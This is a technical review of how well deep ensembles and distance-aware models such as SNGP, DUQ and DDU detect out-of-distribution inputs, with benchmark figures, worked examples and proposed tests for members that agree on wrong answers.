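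The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), compares an ensemble with other methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.906 on near data and 0.932 on far data, almost the same as nearest-neighbour distance (0.905 and 0.928). On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was better on near data (0.827 against 0.799) but worse on far data (0.807 against 0.822). It also raised accuracy on the known classes from 77.1% to 80.5%, which the distance method cannot do. A user who already runs an ensemble for its accuracy therefore gets better detection without extra compute, but someone who needs only a detector can probably get one with less.

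No detector in OpenOOD v1.5 is best everywhere. ASH, which simplifies a network's internal activations, scored 0.957 on far data for ImageNet, the highest in the main table, but only 0.785 on far data for CIFAR-10. Near unknowns are also still harder to detect than far ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a score that combines the highest probability with the distance to class centres. This score did much better on far data, especially textures, but consistently did worse on SSB-hard, a near dataset.

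### What pretraining changed

Pretraining brought the largest early improvement in detecting unknown classes similar to the training classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, using this single network's highest class probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.977. In the harder reverse task, with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, a score based on feature distance raised the best known AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96, about what the researchers scored when they did the task by eye. Using one example image per unknown class raised it to 0.987.

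Varied pretraining seems to produce these gains by giving a network features that also separate classes outside the final task. Higher accuracy does not explain them, since a pretrained convolutional network was nearly as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the transformer (97.5% against 98.1%), but its highest class probability detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of only 0.859. Transformers are not better in general either, since those that Zhang and colleagues tested, pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, had no clear advantage over convolutional networks. However, ImageNet-21k probably includes many objects that the test treats as unknown, and Țifrea and colleagues caution that the gains appear only on very specific datasets.

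Later and larger models still do not perfectly separate near unknowns from the training classes. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, improved detection of both near and far unknowns on ImageNet, while CLIP, which learns from images with captions, clearly helped only with far ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models up to the largest DINOv2 on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near dataset. They trained a linear classifier on the models' features using labels that marked which images were unknown, which real detectors do not have. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, and ordinary detectors did worse.

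### Does a classifier's uncertainty answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that this gap reflects a basic mistake, because a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits an input, whereas a detector should determine whether the input comes from outside the known classes. A network that separates cats from dogs may rely on features that an airplane shares with one of them. It would then classify the airplane confidently, and its training would not have discouraged this.

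A network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar image and confident about an image from an unknown class. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which justifies uncertainty about the label even though the images are familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar images, and detection was no better than chance. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unknown ones.

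They report even worse results for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, but part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. SNLI, one of the two datasets meant to represent unknown classes, uses the same three labels as the training data. Its sentences are therefore shifted inputs by the definitions used here, and a model that can still label them correctly need not flag them.

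Li and colleagues argue that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty concerns labels and model parameters, so it can miss inputs from unseen classes even though it is supposed to measure what the model has not learned. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and the parameters become better known. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, it would vanish, even though the model had learned nothing about airplanes.

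One experiment used features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. A Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, represented uncertainty about that layer. As training examples were added, the distribution narrowed and detection of unknown inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

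### How the argument fares against ensembles' successes

An AUROC above 0.9 shows that uncertainty about labels is often a good substitute for measuring novelty, at least on the benchmark's datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such methods sometimes get reasonable results, but object that nothing guarantees they will work on the next unknown class. The success of ensembles doesn't refute this. If Xia and Bouganis are right, ensembles do better because averaging removes the random part of each member's detection errors, whereas the errors that Li and colleagues describe are largely systematic. For example, every member should be unsure about a photograph of two objects, and every member may confidently call a dog a cat if its training never required it to tell them apart.

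Their claim that detection gets worse with more data is less certain for deep ensembles. Enough examples can determine all the weights of a linear last layer, and therefore its predictions on any input, including airplanes. In a deep network, many settings of the weights fit the same data equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. Quint uses this by randomly changing one layer of a trained network and then refitting the next layer to restore the original outputs on familiar data. The resulting networks agree on that data but can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

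Members of a deep ensemble might keep disagreeing on unknown classes no matter how many examples of known classes they train on, but Quint notes that an OOD input can still produce little disagreement. A direct test would train ensembles on increasing amounts of data from the same ten classes and measure how well each one detects unknown classes. The gains from pretraining don't show whether more data from the same classes would help, because pretraining adds new kinds of images as well as more images.

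### Thresholds chosen on easy unknowns

A detector that does well on a benchmark can still perform poorly in use, most simply because its user tested it on unknowns unlike those it later encounters. Suppose the user of Quint's ensemble picks a threshold that catches 95% of far unknowns, which also flags about 19% of familiar images. If the scores of familiar and near-unknown images follow normal distributions with equal spread, the near AUROC of 0.911 puts their averages 1.9 standard deviations apart. This simple model predicts a false-positive rate of 40% at 95% recall on near unknowns, which matches the measured rate. At the user's threshold, it predicts that the ensemble would catch about 85% of near unknowns and miss about 15%, three times the 5% it misses among far unknowns.

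A threshold that flags only 5% of images from the training classes would catch about 60% of images from similar classes outside the training set. In-distribution data are enough to set this threshold, but not to estimate how many unknown inputs it will miss.

### Alarms on harmless shift

Detectors also flag images of known classes that look different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes to the known-class test data. A good detector should not flag these images, because their classes are in the training set. The AUROC of a single network's highest probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near unknowns, and most other methods lost more than 0.10. But the network's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54% on the enlarged set, so some of the extra flags would have caught wrong answers.

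That experiment did not include deep ensembles, but Zamyatin and colleagues' measurements suggest that deep ensembles have the same problem. Their ensemble's average entropy was 0.14 on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.59 on heavily corrupted ones, and 0.83 on house numbers, so the corrupted images were closer to the house numbers than to the clean images. Disagreement made up 33% of the total on house numbers and 30% on corrupted images, too small a difference to distinguish new classes from corruption.

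Training a network to flag images from unknown classes can make it less accurate on shifted images of known classes. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which had the best near-OOD result in the CIFAR-10 table, lowered this accuracy by more than 10%. A hospital that expects new scanners more often than new diseases could lose more than it gains from such training.

### Rare unknowns and false alarms

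Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms when unknown inputs are rare. Suppose a system with Quint's ensemble receives 10,000 images, 100 near unknowns and 9,900 familiar ones. The first row of the table uses the measured false-positive rate, and the others use the normal model. The last column assumes that only 10 of the 10,000 images are unknown.

| Familiar images flagged | Unknowns caught, of 100 | False alarms | Real alarms, 1% unknown | Real alarms, 0.1% unknown |
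|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 34 | 99 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 0.14% | 14 | 14 | 50% | 9% |

The AUROC of 0.911 does not reflect this rarity. With 99 familiar images for each unknown one, a small share of the familiar images outnumbers all the unknown ones. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to miss 86 of the 100 unknown images. The figures for the strictest thresholds are the least certain, because they depend on the extreme tails of the distributions. On a test set that is half unknown, as in Țifrea and colleagues' experiments, 92% of the alarms at the 5% threshold would be real.

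Whether such a detector is useful depends on how much work or disruption each flagged image causes. At the 5% threshold, a person would check about nine flagged images for each one found from an unknown class. That may be acceptable for a weekly review of X-rays, but not for a vehicle that brakes at every alarm.

The share of flagged inputs can be informative even when individual alarms are not. If it rises from 5% to 8% at a fixed threshold, the normal model implies that about 5% of the inputs are now near unknowns, if nothing else has changed. A new camera could cause the same rise, so the operator has to look at a sample of the flagged images to find the cause.

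## Finding out when members agree on a wrong answer

No threshold on disagreement can catch a mistake that every member makes in the same way. If five members each misclassified 40% of some shifted inputs and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together on only about 1% of those inputs. Real members share far more of their mistakes. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained five ImageNet classifiers and showed them photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, so every answer was wrong. On average, the five gave 1.23 different answers per photograph. Any disagreement produces at least two answers, so the members disagreed on at most 23% of the photographs and chose the same wrong class on at least 77%. These members shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in their last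 two layers. Fully separate networks probably agree less often, but they can still make the same mistakes.

### Disagreement inherited from the random start

Linear regression shows most clearly what disagreement consists of. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives it for a model with more input features than training examples. Let the rows of the matrix X be the training inputs, let w* be the true weights, and let the labels be y = Xw*, without noise. Each member starts from random weights w₀, whose components are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Training lowers the loss ½‖Xw − y‖², whose gradient is

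Xᵀ(Xw − y).

This gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every training step moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. Let P be the projection onto the remaining directions, which are perpendicular to every training input. Training never changes Pw, so it stays at its random starting value Pw₀. In the covered directions, training continues until the member fits the data, which forces the weights there to match the true ones. The trained weights are therefore

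w = w* + P(w₀ − w*).

For a new input x, the members' average prediction differs from the true value by Px·w*, while the variance of their predictions is α²‖Px‖². The error depends on the true weights w*, but the variance depends only on the input and on the spread α of the starting weights, which the user chooses.

Suppose the training data vary only along the first axis, the true weights are (1, 5), and the members' initial weights have a spread of α = 0.1. Every member learns a first weight of 1 and keeps its random initial second weight, which is close to 0.

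| Input | Truth | Members' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2, with no spread |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 0, give or take 0.1 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 2, give or take 0.1 |
| (2, 0), after the first true weight has changed to 3 | 6 | 2, with no spread |

At (0, 1), the error is 50 times the spread. Starting with α = 5 would have made the spread as large as the error, but the user would have had to know roughly how large the unknown weight was to choose that value. Young shows that if the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². In a test with 60 features, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance was correct only where α equalled τ.

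The factor (α/τ)² affects ranking less than error bars, because it is the same for every input and the members still disagree most where the data constrain the prediction least. Weight decay can remove even this pattern, because it shrinks the part of each member's initial weights that fitting the data leaves unchanged. With enough training, all the members of a linear ensemble become identical. The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which the input lies in a direction the training data cover, so the members agree exactly and continue to agree after the rule has changed.

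Young also describes a case in which training removes the members' disagreement even though they still lack the information needed to predict the labels. A network trains on many small datasets, each with its own hidden coin flip. The coin flip mostly determines the labels in one region, but the datasets contain no examples from that region. The best available prediction there is 50/50, and every member converges on it. In an experiment with eight members, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the correct value was 0.53 bits throughout. The members' total uncertainty is still right, because they all predict 50/50. But a user who takes zero disagreement to mean that only noise is left may stop collecting data, although a few labels from the missing region would leave little doubt about the coin flip. More examples of the usual kind would not help.

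### Extrapolating in the same direction

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between the logits of the top class k and another class j is

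z(k) − z(j) = gt + c,

where t is the distance and g and c are constants. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−gt − c)). For g = 1 and c = 0, it is 88% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% in this way in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, since dividing the logits by T only means that the input has to be about T times as far away.

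The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, such as laboratory measurements. It does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but Hein and colleagues note that the same idea can produce noise images that networks classify with high confidence.

An ensemble helps only if its members predict different classes. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles by letting one feature grow while the others stay fixed. Under mild conditions, each member's probabilities converge to fixed values, and so does every score computed from them, including entropy and disagreement. If five members all become fully confident, disagreement is zero when they choose the same class and 0.97 bits when three choose one class and two choose another. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. But disagreement need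 not converge to a low value, so their proof mainly shows that it levels off as the feature grows.

Members are likely to extrapolate alike because their shared data fix the slope at the edge of the training range, and their shared design makes them continue along it. Suppose several networks learn the function x² from points between −3 and 3. To fit the data near x = 3, each needs a slope of about 6 there, and each then continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. They all predict about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 51 at x = 10, where it is 100. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Exactness at Inference* and show that the smoother GELU activation function, common in transformers, does not avoid the problem. Of 15 GELU networks trained on x², 14 ended up growing roughly linearly in both directions.

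Rocha and colleagues also measured how much the members of an ensemble disagree when they extrapolate. In one test, the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42, but its disagreement was only 0.09 times as large, so using it as a margin of error would have underestimated the error elevenfold. In a second test, six networks learned sin(x² + y²), which always lies between −1 and 1. Beyond the training range, their average error was more than 4, and their disagreement was about a quarter of that. Checking for values outside −1 to 1 would have caught many of these predictions more easily than the ensemble did.

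Not all networks extrapolate linearly. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, and that this constant is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings hold, but in different settings. Networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs diverge, while those with many inputs and normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a fixed range, tend to converge.

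Convergence is safer for a classifier trained on equally common classes, because the constant gives every class the same probability. But if 99% of the training scans were healthy, the best guess without looking at a scan is a 99% probability of healthy. Every member has the same training labels, so they would all move towards that same confident answer.

### Different weights, nearly the same function

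Some network designs leave ensemble members little room to disagree. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked things, such as road junctions or the atoms in a molecule, and repeatedly mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) compared ensembles of five such networks with single ones on eight datasets. In classification, the ensembles raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1%, whereas gains of about 20% are typical of older image benchmarks. In regression, the usual gain was about 5%. The ensembles did no better on two datasets split to create a shift, where errors grew but ensembling improved negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

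The worst result came from predicting traffic speeds on a road network.

| Method | NLL | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Same normal distribution for every junction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant did, but its intervals were so overconfident that its NLL was much worse. The last two rows show that better uncertainty estimates were possible on these data.

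Vieira and colleagues tested what the ensembles contributed by keeping each ensemble's average prediction but replacing its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of three regression datasets, this hybrid had nearly the same NLL as the full ensemble, so the gain there came almost entirely from better predictions rather than from disagreement. They also averaged the members' weights to form a single network, which generally did worse than one member. The members therefore computed nearly the same function with different weights.

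A small example shows why mixing neighbours has this effect. Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly, and consider how far one member deviates from the ensemble's average. At each training node the deviation is zero. If it can change by at most δ from one node to the next, then on a chain of k links between two training nodes it can never exceed kδ/2. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version, in which the total variance V over all nodes satisfies

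V ≤ (ρ − E)/λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions, E is the smallest such sum for predictions that fit the training labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Mixing tends to keep ρ small. The bound covers predictions about nodes, not about whole graphs. It applies whether or not the smooth answer is correct, so graph networks agree partly because of their design.

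### Agreement in larger networks

Averaging K independent networks divides the variance of their prediction by K, so two very large ensembles will give almost identical answers. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed this by sorting 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes and treating each group's average as one member. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less on pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement became slowly worse at detecting those pictures.

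Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already act like an ensemble internally, in which case an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy barely changed. Kirsch's experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it. The hypothesis also fits a result from Dern and colleagues for random feature models, where the variance of the members' predictions equals the expected squared change in a prediction if the model became infinitely wide. Wide members agree because more width would not change their answer, which is not evidence that the answer is correct.

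Detection can improve even when members disagree less. Kirsch's wider digit networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, even though the gap in disagreement between the two had narrowed. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found something similar in EfficientNet image networks with 4 to 41 million weights. They held three classes out of training to serve as unknowns. Disagreement made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty in the largest models, a smaller share than in the small models, but the large models were more accurate and better at detecting the unknown classes.

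Part of the fall in disagreement's share of total uncertainty is due to arithmetic. Suppose four of five members are certain of one class, and the fifth gives another class a probability of 1%. The total uncertainty is 0.0208 bits and the members' average uncertainty is 0.0162 bits, which leaves 0.0046 bits of disagreement, or 22% of the total. Christensen and colleagues show that when members are this confident, disagreement has to be the smaller part. With nine certain members and one that gives 1% to another class, the share rises to 29%, in line with their finding that larger ensembles have a higher share. A user who moves to a larger network or changes the number of members therefore needs to reset any threshold on disagreement.

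### A shortcut that every member learns

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Rubinstein and colleagues note that a model can rely on a prominent shortcut instead of features that would predict better on new data. The linear model shows how every member can come to rely on the same shortcut.

Suppose each positive training X-ray contains a disease sign with value 1 and an emergency-ward marker with value 3, while negative X-rays contain neither. The inputs are then (1, 3) with label 1 and (0, 0) with label 0. Only the sign matters medically, so the true weights are (1, 0). But each weight's gradient is proportional to its feature's value, so the marker's weight grows three times as fast as the sign's. Members that start near zero end up with weights of about (0.1, 0.3), which fit the training data perfectly.

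| New patient | Truth | Members' predictions, with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, from the emergency ward | 1 | 1, with no spread |
| Sick, from another ward | 1 | 0.1, give or take 0.09 |
| Healthy, from the emergency ward | 0 | 0.9, give or take 0.09 |

Almost every member misses the sick patient from another ward and raises a false alarm about the healthy one. Changing the seed does not help, because the marker is the larger feature whatever the starting weights are. Real networks are more complicated, but Yu and colleagues suspected a similar cause when networks agreed on the wrong hair colour for blond men.

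### What disagreement is still good for

Disagreement is still somewhat useful despite these limits. It often rises with shift, as on the corrupted images of Zamyatin and colleagues, though Abe and colleagues found that such rises mostly follow the members' own uncertainty. It can also rank errors, as in the fusion study by Kumar, Clauser and colleagues. Țifrea and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles separated familiar images from very different, unfamiliar ones with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97.

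For a single input, however, disagreement among members justifies a closer look, but agreement provides little reassurance. The five members of Rubinstein and colleagues' ensemble gave an average of 1.05 different answers on familiar photographs and 1.23 on those from unknown classes. If every split produced exactly two answers, the members split on 5% of the familiar photographs and 23% of the unknown ones. If 1% of incoming photographs are from unknown classes, the probability that a particular photograph is one of them rises to 4.4% when the members split and falls only to 0.8% when they agree.

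### Training members to disagree

The training data don't prevent ensemble members from agreeing on unfamiliar inputs, so one remedy is to reward them for disagreeing there. Țifrea and colleagues do this using a batch of unlabelled data. Their method helped less on two other sets of similar classes than on CIFAR-10. When half the digits in house numbers were treated as unknown, the AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.95. When half of CIFAR-100's classes were treated as unknown, it rose from 0.78 to 0.81, and catching 95% of the unknown images still meant flagging 59% of the familiar ones. On unknowns far from the training data, the AUROC was at least 0.99.

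If training runs too long, the members also disagree on familiar images, which causes more false alarms, so Țifrea and colleagues stop training when accuracy on labelled validation data peaks. The user also has to fine-tune the members again whenever a batch brings a new kind of input. A single network trained to tell the batch from the original training data is simpler but was less reliable. Its AUROC was 0.85 on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 0.89 for the ensemble, and 0.66 on the CIFAR-100 task, compared with 0.81.

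Rubinstein and colleagues do without such a batch and make members disagree on hard training examples instead. For two members that give probabilities p and q to the first member's top class, the added penalty is

−ln( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) ).

The penalty is 3.9 if both members give the same class a probability of 99%, but only 0.02 if one gives it 99% and the other 1%. The method weights each example's penalty by the ensemble's loss on that example, so the members mainly disagree on examples the ensemble gets wrong. To save computation, it compares one random pair of members at each step and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

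This produced far more disagreement. The version that best detected unknown classes gave an average of 1.4 different answers on photographs of familiar classes and more than 4 on unknown ones. The version that best detected corrupted images was less practical because its five members gave five different answers to almost every image, corrupted or not. Only a finer score based on the members' probabilities separated clean images (3.98) from heavily corrupted ones (4.46). Rubinstein and colleagues picked these versions by how well they detected the shifts being tested, which a user who does not know what shift to expect could not do.

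The averaged predictions also improved. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that a standard network had misclassified, 50 members trained this way were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for 50 ordinary members and 37.9% for a single network.

Kirsch tried to recover disagreement from a network that was already trained. He searched a wide network trained on digits for ten different subsets of its weights that each classify the training digits well. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse for detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy.

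Another option is to lower the members' confidence directly instead of changing how much they disagree. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the nearby images it classified most confidently. This reduced its confidence on noise and on unrelated real images, while test error on the original task stayed about the same.

How much any of these repairs helps depends on why the members agree. In the X-ray example, unlabelled images from other wards could lead one member to rely on the marker and another on the disease sign. Hard training examples might not, because the marker and the disease sign always occur together in that training set. If the rule for labelling familiar-looking inputs has changed, nothing in the old labels would make the members disagree. Rescaling afterwards, as JUCAL does, cannot create disagreement between members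 that agree.

### Tests for false agreement

The most informative test compares error with disagreement at several degrees of shift, such as increasing blur or data from successive years. In regression, if the true value behaves like one more draw from the distribution of the members' predictions, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction should be about (1 + 1/M) times the members' variance, plus any label noise, where M is the number of members. For five members, the factor is 1.2, and the variance is computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four rather than five. If the error is close to this prediction on familiar data but ten times as large as predicted under a strong shift, the members have begun to agree on wrong answers. In classification, the analogous test compares accuracy with how often two members choose the same class. If agreement stays at 90%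 while accuracy drops to 60%, the members share most of their mistakes.

A second test counts the errors that all members share. Here are invented figures for an ensemble checked on 1,000 labelled inputs at each level of shift.

| Shift | Errors | Errors made unanimously | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Mild | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Strong | 400 | 280 | 70% |

An operator who sends every split decision to a person would still let through all the unanimous errors. In this example, total errors grow eightfold, but the errors that get through grow almost nineteenfold. Errors on which every member was at least 90% confident are worth counting separately, because a confidence threshold would miss them too. The precision of the estimated unanimous share depends on the number of errors in the sample, not the number of inputs. If 20 of 40 errors are unanimous, the true share could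 be from about 35% to 65%.

Two checks that take less computation address particular causes. To see whether disagreement comes from the random initialization, the user can train a few extra members with initial weights twice as large. In the linear model this doubles the spread on unfamiliar inputs, so a similar increase in a real network suggests that the spread should not be read as a margin of error. For regression, the user can repeat Vieira and colleagues' substitution and replace the ensemble's variance with one member's. If the NLL on shifted data hardly changes, the disagreement does little to improve the uncertainty estimate.

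The last test is to plant unfamiliar inputs among ordinary ones and count how many the system flags at its usual threshold. Different plants probe different weaknesses:

- For unknown classes, leave one class or one machine out of the training data, train the ensemble, and then feed it the omitted cases.
- For shared extrapolation, move one measurement further and further outside its training range and see whether disagreement keeps rising or levels off.
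- For a suspected shortcut, add the ward's marker to healthy X-rays and remove it from those of sick patients.

If the system flags 62 of 100 planted inputs, it probably misses between 29% and 48% of such inputs. Even if it flags all 100, it could still miss up to about 3%. Planted inputs cover only the kinds of unusual input that the user has thought of, and they cannot show whether the correct answers have changed for inputs that look the same. To detect that change, the user has to keep labelling a random sample of new cases, including some on which all the members agree.

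## Using distance from the training data instead of an ensemble

Ensemble members can agree confidently on an input far from their training data, because an ordinary classifier doesn't measure that distance. Its last layer multiplies the network's features by a set of weights for each class, so its confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between classes. A distance-aware model becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. A single such network can replace an ensemble or serve as one of its members.

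*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) justifies this with a worst-case argument. Suppose there are two classes, and a model with no information about an input gives its top class a probability of p. If the other class is correct, the Brier score is 2p², which is 1.96 for p = 0.99 and 0.5 for p = 0.5. A 50/50 prediction therefore has the lowest worst-case score. The safest model uses its classifier's predictions on inputs like the training data and gives all classes equal probability elsewhere, so it needs some measure of an input's distance from the training data.

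It is pessimistic to assume that every class should get equal probability far from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, acknowledge that an unknown class can resemble a known one, as pickup trucks resemble trucks, and that unequal probabilities then make sense. Equal probabilities would also discard a good prediction when the input is a blurred photograph of a known class.

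### Feature collapse

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images show similar things. Distance-aware models therefore compare features, the values a network computes just before its last layer. But a classifier's features can omit any information that isn't needed to tell its classes apart.

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, and the training data have cats at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0). A network can classify them perfectly using only the first measurement. An unfamiliar input at (1, 8) then has the same feature as a dog, so its distance from the dogs in feature space is zero, a problem called feature collapse. An ensemble does not solve this, since members that all ignore the second measurement would agree that the input is a dog.

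### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, counters feature collapse by limiting how far each layer can stretch or squash distances. It relies on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, then

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

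With α = 0.5, one such layer keeps the input at (1, 8) at least 4 units away from the dogs. But the limits multiply across layers, so ten layers with α = 0.5 could still shrink distances about a thousandfold or stretch them 58-fold. With α = 0.1, ten layers would keep distances between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size, but each layer could hardly change its input. The longer 2022 paper describes strictly preserving distances as impossible and probably undesirable, and recommends a looser limit.

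Spectral normalization enforces the limit during training. The spectral norm λ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. After each training step, the algorithm estimates λ for every weight matrix. If λ exceeds a chosen threshold c, the algorithm multiplies the matrix by c/λ.

The next change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors as exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An exact Gaussian process would need the similarity of every pair of training examples, and the computation would grow with the cube of their number. SNGP instead passes the features through D random cosine functions:

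φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Ah + b).

The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is approximately the similarity of h and h′. The logit is φ(h)ᵀβ. Since the random numbers in A and b stay fixed, this layer learns only the weights in β. D was 1,024 in the experiments.

With two classes, let yᵢ be the label of training example i (0 or 1) and pᵢ its predicted probability of class 1. Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero gives β = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)φ(hᵢ), so the logit of a new input is approximately

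Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²/2).

Each similarity shrinks with distance, so the logit approaches zero far from the training features, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it can keep growing.

The logit also has a variance v, which the algorithm computes from one final pass through the training data:

C⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(hᵢ)φ(hᵢ)ᵀ and v = φ(h)ᵀCφ(h).

If n training examples share the new input's features and no others resemble it, v is about 1/(1 + np(1 − p)). With 1,000 such examples predicted at p = 0.99, v is about 0.09, compared with 1 when there are no similar examples.

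Finally, SNGP shrinks the logit where its variance is high. For two classes and a logit m, a standard approximation is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8))).

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when v = 0. When v = 10, the divisor is 2.22, so the logit falls to 1.80 and the probability to 0.86. At v = 100, the probability is 0.65. The adjustment works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, so it can lower confidence on an unfamiliar image without lowering it on familiar ones.

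With the formulas above, v cannot exceed about 1, and a variance of 1 would only lower 0.98 to 0.97. A variance of 10 requires multiplying the kernel by a larger amplitude, which is an explicit setting in the 2022 version. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the rescaling as SNGP's default, but the 2020 experiments averaged the softmax over ten random draws of the logits instead. The draws involve only the last layer, so each image still passes through the network once.

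### DUQ and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and uses the distance from an input's features to the nearest centre as its uncertainty. To prevent feature collapse, it penalises features that change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. This penalty makes training computationally intensive. Liu and colleagues also object that in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x, the penalty can push g(x) towards zero, so that the layers just copy their input.

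Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses spectral normalization but keeps an ordinary last layer. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under the mixture of these distributions.

### Early comparisons with ensembles

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using 28-layer residual networks and an ensemble of ten. The detection columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

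| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 1.06 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalization only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 1.31 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 1.38 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.94 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
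| DUQ | 71.6% | 0.183 | 1.35 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

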